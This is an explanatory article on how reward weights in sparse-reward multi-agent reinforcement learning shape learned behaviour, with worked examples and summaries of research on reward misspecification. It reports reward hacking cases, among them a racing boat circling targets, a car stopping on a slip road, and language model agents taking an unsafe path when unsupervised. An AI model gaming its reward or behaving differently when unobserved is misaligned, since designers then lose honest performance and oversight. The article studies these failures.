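# Reward weights in sparse-reward multi-agent reinforcement learning: how the size of each reward term shapes what agents learn to do

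## What a weighted reward is and why sparse tasks need one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. The designer writes a reward function, which assigns numbers to events, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program to increase their total. Multi-agent reinforcement learning does this with several programs, called agents, that act in one environment, such as robots in a warehouse or units in a computer game. In many of these tasks, the outcome the designer wants is rare, and early in training it may not happen at all. Designers therefore add smaller rewards for useful steps and penalties for events the agents should avoid. The size of each reward or penalty is its weight. The weights affect both how fast the agents learn and what they learn to do.

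### One agent and several

An agent is a program that takes actions in an environment. At each time step the environment is in some state, such as the position of every cook, pot and plate in a kitchen game. The agent takes an action, such as moving left, then the environment moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward, which is often zero. The agent's policy is the rule that maps its observations to actions. An episode is one run from start to finish, and the return is the total reward in an episode.

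Most algorithms discount later rewards. They multiply a reward that arrives t steps from now by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a number a little below 1, and they look for the policy with the highest expected value of

r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a common setting, a reward of 20 that lies 100 steps ahead counts for about 7.3 now.

When several agents act at once, the next state depends on their joint action, the combination of what all of them do. The agents can all receive the same reward, or each can have its own. With separate rewards, there is usually no single best policy for an agent, because what is best depends on the others. The standard notion of a stable outcome is the Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one per agent, from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer,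 2024) illustrates it with the stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose stag or hare. If both choose stag, each gets 4, and if both choose hare, each gets 2. If only one chooses stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 3. Both choosing stag is an equilibrium because a hunter who switches drops from 4 to 3. Both choosing hare is also an equilibrium, even though both hunters would be better off with the stag, because a hunter who switches alone drops from 2 to 0.

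### Why sparse rewards are harder for a team

A sparse reward is zero except on rare events such as finishing the task. Until such an event first occurs, every policy the algorithm tries returns zero, so the algorithm has no basis for ranking them, and the first success has to come from more or less random behaviour. With a team, the rewarded event often requires several agents to do the right thing together. In the rover task used in *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026), for instance, a point of interest counts as observed only when a minimum number of rovers observe it simultaneously, and the team receives its reward only at the end of the episode.

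A small calculation gives a feel for the numbers. Albrecht and his co-authors describe a foraging game on an 11-by-11 grid with two agents and two items. Each agent has six actions: four moves, "collect" and doing nothing. One agent can collect the first item alone. The second item needs both agents next to it, collecting in the same step. Suppose that both agents act at random, that they are equally likely to be on any of the 119 cells the items leave free, that they never share a cell, and that four free cells border each item. Then, per step:

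- a given agent collects the one-agent item with probability 4/119 × 1/6, or about 1 in 180;
- the pair collects the two-agent item with probability 4/119 × 3/118 × 1/6 × 1/6, or about 1 in 42,000.

Episodes in this game last at most 50 steps, so random play would reach the joint goal about once in 840 episodes. If the item needed a third agent, the chance per step would fall to roughly 1 in 15 million. Assuming an even spread overstates the chance of success, because both agents start in the top corners and the items are in the centre.

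A computer can still manage odds of one in 42,000. Albrecht and colleagues trained agents on this game for a million steps, and both of the simple algorithms they tried found the best joint behaviour, which takes 13 steps. They also rewarded agents for the one-agent item, which probably helped by drawing them to the centre. Long chains of joint actions are much harder to find by chance. *Generative World Models of Tasks* (2025) gives the example of three-a-side robot soccer, where one agent must win the ball and pass it to a second, who must move into space, receive it, turn and shoot. If N agents have |A| actions each, there are |A|ᴺ joint actions at every step. With two agents and six actions each, a specific chain of four joint actions comes up by chance about once in 1.7 million attempts, compared with once in 1,296 for a single agent. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *MIR*, name this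 exponential drop in the share of joint behaviour that earns a reward as one of two main reasons why single-agent exploration methods transfer badly to teams.

Finding the reward once isn't enough, because each agent learns while the others change. Suppose an agent and its partner are both standing next to the two-agent item. If the partner still acts at random, the agent's "collect" action succeeds one time in six. It succeeds nearly every time once the partner has learned to collect there, and never if the partner has learned to go elsewhere. The value of the action changes even though the rules of the game don't. This is called non-stationarity, and it removes most of the convergence guarantees that single-agent algorithms have. Sparse rewards plausibly make it worse, because the few successes on record may have come with a partner policy that no longer exists.

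Another difficulty is credit assignment, the problem of working out which agent and which action earned a reward. In another of the textbook's foraging examples, three agents all try to collect an item and each receives +1. The third agent was too weak to contribute, but the shared reward still reinforces its action and the moves that led to it. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) describes a version of this problem. When an agent was trained from the start alongside a competent imitation of a human player, in most kitchen layouts it never learned to play well and left its partner to collect the reward for both. Training the agent with copies of itself first avoided this.

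### The weighted sum

The usual remedy is reward shaping, which means adding reward terms to speed up learning of a task. Powell, Yu and Tokekar (2026), in *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings*, write the most common form as

R = task reward + Σₖ wₖ fₖ

The task reward is the sparse reward for achieving the designer's stated goal. Each fₖ measures one kind of event. In the simplest case, it is 1 on a step when the event happens and 0 otherwise, but it can also be a graded quantity such as closeness to a pot. The term's weight, wₖ, is positive for a bonus and negative for a penalty.

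Much of the research on this subject uses Overcooked, a simplified version of a commercial video game that Carroll's team built as a test of coordination. Two cooks move around a small grid kitchen. They put three ingredients in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it, and each delivery pays 20 to both players. To speed up training, Carroll and colleagues added rewards for three earlier events and reduced them gradually to zero as training went on. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, give the values that JaxMARL, a widely used software library, attaches to these events:

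| Event | Weight | Times per soup | Reward per soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredient placed in a pot | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Plate picked up | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Finished soup picked up | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| *Added terms together* | | | *17* |
| Soup delivered (task reward) | 20 | 1 | 20 |

The added terms total 17 for every soup, nearly as much as the task reward of 20. Agents also receive them sooner. When the third ingredient goes into the pot, delivery is at least 20 steps away, so with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the task reward is then worth at most 16.4.

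*Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, 2026) compared the bare task reward with rewards that included extra terms written by a language model. In Forced Coordination, a kitchen where neither cook can serve a soup alone, pairs trained on the task reward delivered 1.60 soups per 200-step episode, and pairs trained with the best set of extra terms delivered 5.15. In Cramped Room, where both cooks can reach everything, they delivered 7.40 and 9.40. The true gaps may be smaller, since Urgun and Gungor chose the winning rewards by the same measure they report, and training runs were short. Still, the results fit the argument above, because the bare reward was workable in the easy kitchen and did badly where every soup needed a handover.

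### Intended objective, task reward and proxy reward

When the designer adds reward terms, the agents no longer train on the stated goal. The intended objective is what the designer wants, whether or not any reward expresses it. The task reward is the sparse reward for the stated outcome. The proxy reward is whatever reward the agents train on, treated as a stand-in for the intended objective.

All three appear in a benchmark based on the strategy game StarCraft II, which Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues introduced in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019). Each agent controls one unit in a battle, and the aim is to win as many battles as possible. A sparse option gives +1 for a win and -1 for a loss. The default option, which they encourage everyone to use so that results are comparable, rewards damage dealt and enemy units killed, with a bonus for winning. Under the default, a losing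 team can still collect reward for the damage it dealt.

The task reward itself can fail to capture the intended objective. Carroll's team wanted agents that work well with people, and used the reward from delivered soups as a measure of that. Agents trained with copies of themselves scored very well together but much worse when paired with a model of human play, so the reward they earned with their copies was a poor guide to how they would do with other partners. The added bonuses can't fully explain this gap, because they had gone to zero by the end of training.

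Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, is behaviour that scores well on the stated reward while defeating its purpose. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes the best-known case, an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course but none directly for progress in the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but scored about 20% higher on average than human players.

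*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a formal definition, in which a proxy is unhackable if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. The Overcooked weights above fail this demanding standard when the true reward is the 20 per delivery. A pair that makes and delivers one soup collects 37 in total. A pair that makes three soups and leaves them all on the counter collects 51, so the proxy return rises while the true return falls from 20 to 0. A pair that delivers all three collects 111, and a good learning algorithm might well find that policy. Calling a proxy hackable means that some possible policies game it, not necessarily that the highest-scoring one does.

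### What counts as re-weighting

Re-weighting changes the weights but not the events that the reward terms record. Powell's team, for example, fix six features of the Overcooked kitchen and treat a reward shaping as a list of six weights, each between 0 and 10. They motivate this with the example of self-driving cars from different companies, which share the goal of reaching a destination but may weight speed and safety differently.

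Adding a new term is a different operation, because it makes the reward depend on something it previously ignored. Urgun and Gungor did this when they had a language model write reward programs. Redefining an event belongs here as well. The original Overcooked reward paid for picking up a plate only while a soup was cooking, and dropping that condition would change fₖ even if the weight stayed at 3. Sometimes both kinds of change are available in one formula. Kang and colleagues subtract a penalty when the team enters certain chosen states. Changing the size of the penalty is re-weighting, while choosing different states changes the term. The line blurs only at zero, since raising a weight from 0 to 3 has the same effect as adding the term. (Potential-based shaping, a special form of added term that provably leaves the best policies for the task unchanged, is an exception to much of what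 follows, and the Overcooked bonuses don't have that form.)

Papers in this field also use the word "weight" for numbers that aren't part of the reward. The algorithm that Carroll and colleagues used trains a network to choose actions and predict returns, and a coefficient (0.5 in some kitchens, 0.1 in others) sets how much the prediction error counts in each update. Other methods replay some stored experiences more often than others, or scale the gradients used to adjust the network. These settings can determine whether training succeeds and which policy it produces, but they don't change the return of any given policy. A delivered soup is worth 20 whether the coefficient is 0.5 or 0.1. Raising the plate bonus from 3 to 10, by contrast, changes the return of every policy that picks up plates, and can change which of two policies scores higher.

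## How the weights decide which behaviour scores best

When every agent in a team receives the same reward, the team can be treated as one decision maker with a single return to maximise. Its joint policy maps the agents' observations to a joint action. This simple case shows the effect of the weights alone. In practice, learning may not find the best joint policy, and agents with separate rewards have no common return.

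### Three facts about the best policy

Write N_k(π) for the expected number of events of kind k in an episode when the team follows policy π. The expected return is then

J(π) = w₁N₁(π) + w₂N₂(π) + …

The task reward is one of these terms. With discounting, an event at step t counts as γᵗ instead of 1. The policy and the environment determine the counts, and the designer chooses the weights. The best policy is the one with the highest J. Three facts about this policy follow from the formula.

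Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change how policies rank, because every policy's return is multiplied by that number too. Only the ratios between weights affect the ranking. The scale may still affect learning, since an algorithm's settings often suit rewards of a certain size. Adding a constant to the reward at every step can change the ranking, because a positive constant favours long episodes and a negative one favours short ones.

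Raising one weight never lowers the count of its event in the best policy. Suppose π is best at the old weights and π′ is best after w_k rises by δ. With J still standing for the return at the old weights,

J(π) ≥ J(π′)

J(π′) + δN_k(π′) ≥ J(π) + δN_k(π)

Adding the two lines and cancelling gives N_k(π′) ≥ N_k(π). Making a penalty harsher therefore never increases the number of penalised events. The proof covers only the event whose weight changed. Other counts, including the number of times the team finishes its task, can go up or down.

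The best policy stays the same over a range of weights and then switches abruptly. If one weight varies and the others are fixed, each policy's return is a straight line whose slope is the policy's count N_k, and the best return at any weight is given by the highest line. When the numbers of states and actions are finite, there are finitely many deterministic policies (ones that never randomise), and at least one of them is always among the best. A graph of the best return against the weight therefore consists of finitely many straight segments. The same policy remains best along each segment, and where two segments meet, the best policy switches to one with a different count.

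### A route past a hazard

Suppose a team has to leave a building. Reaching the exit pays 10, each step costs 0.1, and the episode lasts at most 50 steps. The short route takes 6 steps, with 0.3 expected hazard hits. The long route takes 16 steps, with 0.05 expected hits. Each hit costs h, and there is no discounting. The team could also stay where it is, which avoids the hazard but costs 0.1 for each of 50 steps. The returns are:

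- short route: 10 − 0.6 − 0.3h = 9.4 − 0.3h
- long route: 10 − 1.6 − 0.05h = 8.4 − 0.05h
- never leaving: −5

| Cost per hit (h) | Short route | Long route | Never leaving | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.4 | 8.4 | −5 | Short route |
| 4 | 8.2 | 8.2 | −5 | Short and long tie |
| 10 | 6.4 | 7.9 | −5 | Long route |
| 100 | −20.6 | 3.4 | −5 | Long route |
| 268 | −71.0 | −5.0 | −5 | Long and never leaving tie |
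| 300 | −80.6 | −6.6 | −5 | Never leaving |

The short route scores best when h is below 4, the long route when h is between 4 and 268, and never leaving when h is above 268. Expected hits fall from 0.3 to 0.05 and then to 0, as the proof requires. A designer who tracked only hits would see an improvement at both switches, even though the team stops reaching the exit at the second.

Raising h from 5 to 250 has no effect on the best policy, while raising it from 3.9 to 4.1 changes the route. The size of the exit reward doesn't affect the choice between the two routes, because both earn it, but it does affect when the team gives up. With an exit reward of 20, the upper threshold rises from 268 to 468. The thresholds also depend on which options exist. If there were no long route, or if the team never discovered it in training, the team would switch directly from the short route to staying put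 at h = 48.

### Weights as exchange rates

The ratio of two weights determines how many occurrences of one event count as much as one occurrence of the other. With a step cost of 0.1, a penalty of 4 makes one hit as bad as 40 extra steps. The long route takes 10 more steps and avoids 0.25 hits, which is 40 extra steps per hit avoided, so the best-scoring route switches at h = 4. A designer can set this ratio before training by deciding how many extra steps are acceptable to prevent one hit.

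*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the rewards in 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and proposed eight checks for spotting flaws in them. One check looks for indifference points, the risk levels at which two options score the same. In the exit example with h = 4, a six-step route scores the same as never leaving when it brings 3.6 hits per trip. So a penalty that sends the team the long way round would still favour a six-step route with three hits over staying inside, which few designers would accept if a hit meant a wrecked robot.

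Published driving rewards do badly on this check. Under the most risk-averse reward that Knox and his co-authors assessed, driving remained acceptable at about 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-olds. The weak crash penalty matters when the car can gain something by taking a risk. If careful driving takes little extra time, it can still score best, so a car trained on such a reward would not necessarily crash that often.

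Another check looks for two reward terms that measure the same outcome. When that happens, no single weight shows how much the outcome is really worth relative to others. This happens in Overcooked, where the bonuses add to the total reward for each delivered soup. Knox and colleagues also suggest expressing driving rewards in a currency, which would give each weight a meaning that people can check without looking at how agents behave.

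### When a wrong weight does harm

If the designer's true penalty for a hit is 10, training with h = 5 does no harm, because the long route is best at both values. Training with h = 3 leads to the short route, which scores 6.4 under the true penalty, compared with 7.9 for the long route. Training with h = 300 leads to never leaving, which scores −5.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) carried out one of the first systematic studies of such errors in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They built nine proxy rewards in four simulated environments: road traffic with some self-driving cars, social-distancing rules in an epidemic, insulin dosing, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy and scored them on a separate true reward. Four of the proxies were misweighted, meaning they covered the same concerns as the true reward but gave them different weights. Another four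 measured a concern differently from the true reward, for instance by using average speed in place of commuting time. The ninth measured traffic speed only near a motorway junction.

The main experiment varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those it fell suddenly. In one traffic simulation, a self-driving car had to join a motorway, and the proxy reward was the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small networks merged, which slowed the other cars slightly, while agents with larger networks stopped the car on the slip road. This kept the motorway traffic moving fast, but the stopped car made no progress and the average commute got longer.

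Only one of the four misweighted proxies, the one that penalised lane changes too little, is among the five harmful cases. This fits the exit example, where large errors in h can leave the best policy unchanged. But the count probably understates the risk from bad weights. The harmful epidemic proxy left out political cost, which is equivalent to giving it a weight of zero, though Pan and colleagues classify omissions separately from misweighting. In Riverraid, where the proxy penalised jerky movement too little, the true reward didn't fall as networks grew, but it did fall with longer training, after rising at first.

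The straight lines help explain the sudden falls. A larger network can represent more policies, which adds more lines. If a new line lies above all the old ones, the best available policy changes abruptly, even though the weights stay the same. The new policy can earn more or less true reward than the old one. In the exit example with h = 50, a team that knows only the short route scores best by staying inside, but once it also knows the long route, it scores best by leaving.

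More recent work suggests that greater capability doesn't always make reward hacking worse. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017, into text and trained single language models on them. The models receive an observed reward, while a hidden reward measures what the designer wanted. In one environment, a short path crosses a hazardous area, and the observed penalty for using it disappears when no supervisor is present, which in effect sets the penalty's weight to zero. After training, two of three runs with a 7-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden reward of about 10. A 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 and 25, but still took the unsafe path when unsupervised. Training created the gap between observed and hidden reward, because the untrained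 models scored poorly on both.

Çağatan and Zhao's boat-race environment rewards the agent for entering arrow tiles in the right direction, which is meant to make it complete laps. The trained 7- and 14-billion-parameter models instead stepped back and forth over a single arrow, earning an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0. A much larger model, which had no training on the task, completed laps and earned an observed reward of about 24 and a hidden reward of about 48. The observed rewards for the two behaviours are so close that even a slight change in the weights might reverse their order, and an agent probably settles on whichever behaviour it finds first. Çağatan and Zhao similarly conclude that the models settled on the first rewarding trick and never tried a full lap. They also tested finer credit assignment, prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer memory of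 past moves and a bonus for randomness, mostly in other environments, but none of these fixed this kind of failure. The evidence at 14 billion parameters is weaker because the budget ran out before the runs in this environment and one other had converged.

### Why unhackable proxies are rare

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy reward unhackable if increasing its return never lowers the true return. They prove that, when policies may randomise, a proxy is unhackable only if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return or both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

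Because the return is linear in the counts of hits and steps, the weights fix how many steps one hit is worth. Suppose the true reward penalises a hit as much as 100 steps, while the proxy reward penalises it as much as 50. A change in behaviour that saves 75 steps and causes one more hit then raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. Randomised policies can be adjusted by small amounts in every direction the environment allows, so if hits and steps can vary separately, some adjustment will save between 50 and 100 steps per extra hit. This can be ruled out only if a hit is worth the same number of steps under both rewards, which means that one set of weights is a multiple of the other.

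The exit example shows how this can happen even when the proxy and true rewards share the same best policy. Suppose the true penalty for a hit is h = 10 and the proxy penalty is h = 5. Under both penalties, the long route scores best, the short route second and staying put last. Now add a mixed policy that takes the long route 93% of the time and stays put otherwise. It scores 7.2 against the short route's 7.9 at h = 5, but 7.0 against 6.4 at h = 10. If training moved the team from the mixed policy to the short route, the proxy return would rise and the true return would fall. With enough further training, the team would still learn to take the long route.

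Skalse and his co-authors show that considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help, because both sets still leave room for small adjustments in every direction. For a finite list of policies, however, they prove that some useful unhackable proxy always exists. The three unmixed policies in the exit example form such a list. If the true cost is h = 3, a proxy with h = 4 gives the two routes the same score, while the true reward ranks the short one higher. The proxy is unhackable on this list because it loses that distinction without reversing any.

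Their example of a cleaning robot shows how much error a proxy can contain without becoming hackable when the list of behaviours is finite. The robot can clean any combination of three rooms, and the proxy gives a reward of 1 for each. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, the proxy is unhackable. If the third room is worth 3 instead, the proxy scores cleaning the first two rooms higher than cleaning only the third (2 against 1), although cleaning the third is worth more (3 against 2.5).

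Skalse and his co-authors acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a later definition, which starts with a reference policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it: hacking occurs if the best policy for the proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy is the short route and the true penalty for a hit is h = 10. A proxy with h = 5 doesn't lead to hacking, because it raises the team's true return from 6.4 to 7.9. A proxy with h = 300 does, because the team stops leaving and its true return falls to −5. Yet on the short route, both proxies correlate perfectly with the true reward, since only the number of hits varies from trip to trip. A high correlation under current behaviour is therefore weak evidence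 of what will happen after optimisation. Pan's team also found reward hacking in cases where the proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated.

### Goodhart's law in reinforcement learning

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people aim for it. In reinforcement learning, it describes training in which the true return first rises with the proxy return, then falls as the proxy return keeps rising. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this pattern with geometry.

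A policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. These points form a polytope, a flat-faced solid in many dimensions, whose corners are deterministic policies. A reward function is an arrow in the same space, and policies whose points lie further in its direction earn higher returns. Multiplying all the reward weights by the same positive number changes the arrow's length but not its direction, while changing their ratios generally turns it. The angle between the proxy reward's arrow and the true reward's arrow measures how much the two rewards differ, after removing any part of each arrow that adds the same return to every policy. The angle is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies the same way.

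Training that starts inside the solid moves roughly along the proxy's arrow. This also raises the true return if the angle between that arrow and the true reward's arrow is below 90 degrees. When the path reaches a face of the solid, it turns and follows the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy return. After the turn, the true return may keep rising or start to fall. A fall is less likely when the angle between the arrows is small. It becomes more likely as training goes on, because the faces that the path meets later are closer to perpendicular to the proxy's arrow.

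The same thing can happen in the exit example. Suppose the true penalty for a hit is h = 3, the proxy penalty is h = 10, and the team starts by choosing each of the three options a third of the time. Its true return is 3.9 and its proxy return is 3.1. If training first removes staying put, so that the team splits its trips evenly between the two routes, the true return rises to 8.38 and the proxy return to 7.15. The probability of staying put can't go below zero, so the proxy return can then rise only if the team shifts to the long route. Taking only the long route raises the proxy return to 7.9 but lowers the true return to 8.25.

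Karwowski and his co-authors tested how often training on a proxy reward first raises and then lowers the true return. They used small simulated environments with randomly generated rewards and proxies at varying distances from the true reward. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,000 cases. Since the rewards were random, this figure isn't an estimate of how often hand-chosen weights go wrong. They also derived a rule for stopping early, which requires an upper limit on the angle between the two rewards. Training ends once the proxy return rises too slowly, relative to the change in behaviour, to guarantee that the true return isn't falling. The rule prevented every fall in their tests, but the average loss of true return was between 10% and 44%, depending on the environment. They therefore recommend it mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

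### Trade-offs that no fixed weighting selects

Changing the weights can't separate two behaviours that have the same event counts, because their returns are equal under any weights. The designer then needs a new reward term that differs between them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in language models, where a flawed evaluator may give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score.

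Some policies can't score best under any weights, even though their counts are distinctive. Suppose the building also has a middle route, with 12 steps and 0.2 expected hits. It is safer than the short route and faster than the long one, so a designer might reasonably want it. With a step cost of 0.1, it beats the short route only when h is above 6 and the long route only when h is below about 2.7, so no value of h satisfies both conditions. Changing the step cost doesn't help, because it scales both limits by the same factor.

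Research on multi-objective reinforcement learning, which keeps the reward terms separate, describes this using the Pareto front. A policy is on the front if no other policy improves on one objective without doing worse on another. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) explains that a weighted sum can't pick out points where the front curves inwards. *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making* (2022) traces the result for reinforcement learning to work by Vamplew and colleagues in 2008. In an experiment in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025), a learning algorithm still failed to recover the front after trying 11 sets of weights. The extra runs either found no optimal solution or found one that other weights had already produced.

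However, *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that in discounted problems, some set of weights can recover every point on the convex front. The two claims are consistent if policies can randomise. If the team takes the short and long routes half the time each, it averages 11 steps and 0.175 hits, which beats the middle route on both. The middle route is then no longer on the front, so failing to recover it doesn't worsen the averages the team can achieve. But a designer may care about individual trips rather than averages. If the team must always leave within 12 steps, the random mixture misses the deadline half the time, while the middle route always meets it.

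Randomising is also harder for a team whose agents act separately. If two agents each toss their own coin to choose between two routes, they choose different routes half the time. To randomise and still always take the same route, they need a coin toss that both can see.

Other ways of combining objectives can select the middle route. The Chebyshev method scores a policy by its largest weighted distance from an ideal point on any objective, so lower scores are better. Suppose the ideal is 6 steps and 0.05 hits, and both distances are scaled so that the gap between the short and long routes is 1. Those two routes then score 1, while the middle route scores 0.6 and is selected. However, this score isn't a sum of rewards over time, so an agent can't optimise it by looking only at its current state. In the 2025 comparison, both the Chebyshev method and the weighted sum also lost some good solutions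 that they had found earlier in training.

Even when randomising is acceptable, no weighting makes it the only best choice. At h = 4, the short route, the long route and every mixture of them have the same return. At any other value, one route alone has the highest return. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which this matters. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a central point. It can remain in a region, but must leave the central point after one step and pass through that point to change regions. Choosing at random between the two available moves achieves the goal, with a third of the time in each place.

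No fixed weights lead to this behaviour. If one region gives more reward than the other, the best policy never visits the lower-reward region. If the regions give equal reward and the centre gives less, the best policy is to stay in one region. If the centre gives more, the agent should return to it every second step, so it spends only half its time in the regions instead of the required two thirds. If all three give equal reward, every policy scores the same, whether or not it is useful.

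Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve the problem by changing the weights while the agent operates. The weight of a region rises when the agent has spent too little time there and falls when it has spent more than enough, and the policy takes the current weights as an input. They prove that, under certain conditions, the agent meets its targets in the long run and comes close to the best possible result. If the weights stop changing, the agent is left with a policy for one fixed set of weights, which may not meet the targets.

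## Bonuses for subgoals

A subgoal is an intermediate step that helps a team reach its goal, such as pressing a switch that opens a door. A bonus for a subgoal gives the learning algorithm a reward to learn from long before the team first completes the task. But agents may learn to pursue the subgoal for its own sake. This can happen when they can collect the same bonus repeatedly, or when finishing the task ends their chance to collect more.

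### A switch on the long route

In the exit example with a penalty of h = 10 per hit, the long route scores best, at 7.9, but the designer worries that the team won't find it in training. To draw the team that way, the designer adds a switch two steps along the long route, ahead of the hazard. Each press earns a reward of b and takes two steps. The team can walk past the switch without pressing it, but can't turn back to the short route.

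Two steps cost 0.2, so when b is below 0.2 a press costs more than it pays, and the best policy is to walk past. Above 0.2, every press makes a profit. The walk to the exit uses 16 of the 50 steps, which leaves time for 17 presses if the team exits at the last moment. If it gives up on the exit, it saves the 14 steps between the switch and the exit, which is enough for 7 more presses, and it avoids the expected hazard cost of 0.5. The returns are:

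- leaving at once: 7.9
- pressing 17 times, then leaving: 10 − 5 − 0.5 + 17b = 4.5 + 17b
- pressing 24 times and never leaving: −5 + 24b

The last two are equal when 7b = 9.5, or b ≈ 1.36.

| Bonus per press (b) | Leave at once | Press, then leave | Never leave | Best policy | Its return without the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.9 | 6.2 | −2.6 | Leave at once | 7.9 |
| 0.2 | 7.9 | 7.9 | −0.2 | First two tie | 7.9 or 4.5 |
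| 1 | 7.9 | 21.5 | 19.0 | Press, then leave | 4.5 |
| 1.36 | 7.9 | 27.6 | 27.6 | Last two tie | 4.5 or −5 |
| 2 | 7.9 | 38.5 | 43.0 | Never leave | −5 |

Even a bonus of 2 can outweigh an exit reward of 10, because by walking to the exit the team gives up the bonus for every press it would otherwise have made. In the middle range, from 0.2 to 1.36, the team reaches the exit in every episode, so a designer who tracks only the success rate would miss the problem.

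The time limit does not affect either threshold, but it does affect how much the bonus harms the team's performance. With a limit of 500 steps and b = 1, the team would press the switch 242 times before leaving, and its return, not counting the bonus, would fall to −40.5.

A team can wait until the last moment only if it can tell how much time is left. In a task with no time limit, a press leaves the team's situation unchanged. If one press was worthwhile, the next one is too, so the team either leaves at once or never leaves.

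### How a small error can produce the worst outcome

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, analysed a task without a time limit in which a slightly wrong reward leads to the worst possible behaviour. The task has one agent and three states:

- the common state, with a reward of 0 per step;
- the subgoal, with a reward of −1;
- the goal, with a large reward M.

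The agent chooses between "move" and "stay". In the common state, "move" takes it to the subgoal with a small probability ε and otherwise leaves it where it is. From the subgoal, "move" always leads to the goal. From the goal, the agent always returns to the common state. By choosing "stay", the agent can remain in the common state or at the subgoal indefinitely. The score is the long-run average reward per step.

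Suppose M = 20 and ε = 1/30. An agent that always moves spends an average of 30 steps in the common state, plus one at the subgoal and one at the goal, so a full round takes 32 steps on average. Now suppose the designer mistakenly rewards the subgoal with M/20 = 1 instead of −1.

| Policy | True reward per step | Proxy reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Always move | (20 − 1)/32 ≈ 0.59 | (20 + 1)/32 ≈ 0.66 |
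| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Go to the subgoal and stay there | −1 | 1 |

The best policy under the proxy is to stay at the subgoal forever, which is the worst policy under the true reward. The proxy reward is still 20 times as large at the goal as at the subgoal, but the agent can be at the goal only once in 32 steps and at the subgoal on every step.

The result depends on how hard the goal is to revisit. If ε were 1/15, a round would take 17 steps and always moving would earn a proxy reward of 21/17, or about 1.24 per step, which is more than staying would earn. A subgoal reward of M/20 does harm only if ε is below 1/19, whatever the size of M. With ε = 1/30 and M = 20, any subgoal reward above about 0.65 does harm.

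Marklund and colleagues describe this kind of error as conflating reward with value. The reward of a state is what the agent receives there. Its value, V\*, also counts what the agent can expect afterwards if it follows the best policy, measured as the total reward above the long-run average. In the worked example, if the common state has a value of 0, the goal has a value of 19.4 and the subgoal 17.8. The subgoal's value is high because it is one step from the goal, even though its reward is negative. A proxy reward r̂ conflates the true reward r with value if

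c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)·r + β·V\*

for some c > 0, some constant k and some β above 0 and at most 1. The number β is the degree of conflation. At β = 1 the proxy simply pays the agent for being in a promising position. The constants c and k are there because rescaling the proxy, or adding the same amount to every step, doesn't change how policies rank in a task that never ends. The proxy in the table has a β of about 0.11, and with these values of M and ε, anything above about 0.09 makes staying at the subgoal the best policy.

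Their first theorem concerns what happens as the goal becomes more valuable and harder to revisit. For any minimum degree of conflation, however small, if M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that is best under a proxy with at least that much conflation has a true average reward of −1. The proof assumes that ε is below a third of this minimum and that M is above 9 divided by the minimum squared. For a minimum of 0.1, the proof needs M above 900, but the worked example shows that a much smaller M can be enough.

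A rough calculation shows why the theorem holds. The subgoal's value is close to M, so a proxy with conflation β gives about βM for each step spent there. An agent that always moves receives M about once every 1/ε steps, or about εM per step. Staying therefore yields more reward once β exceeds ε by enough to offset the subgoal's penalty of 1. As ε shrinks and M grows, the β needed approaches zero.

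From this example, Marklund and colleagues draw two properties that make a task sensitive to such errors:

- Some states give a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
- Some states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but their reward is well below average.

In the exit task, reaching the exit ends the episode, so the team can collect that reward only once, while the switch is close by and available on almost every step. Many sparse-reward tasks give their main reward only once per episode, almost by definition. Designers also tend to choose subgoals that agents can reach easily, because those help early in training, so the subgoal is likely to be close by and often available too.

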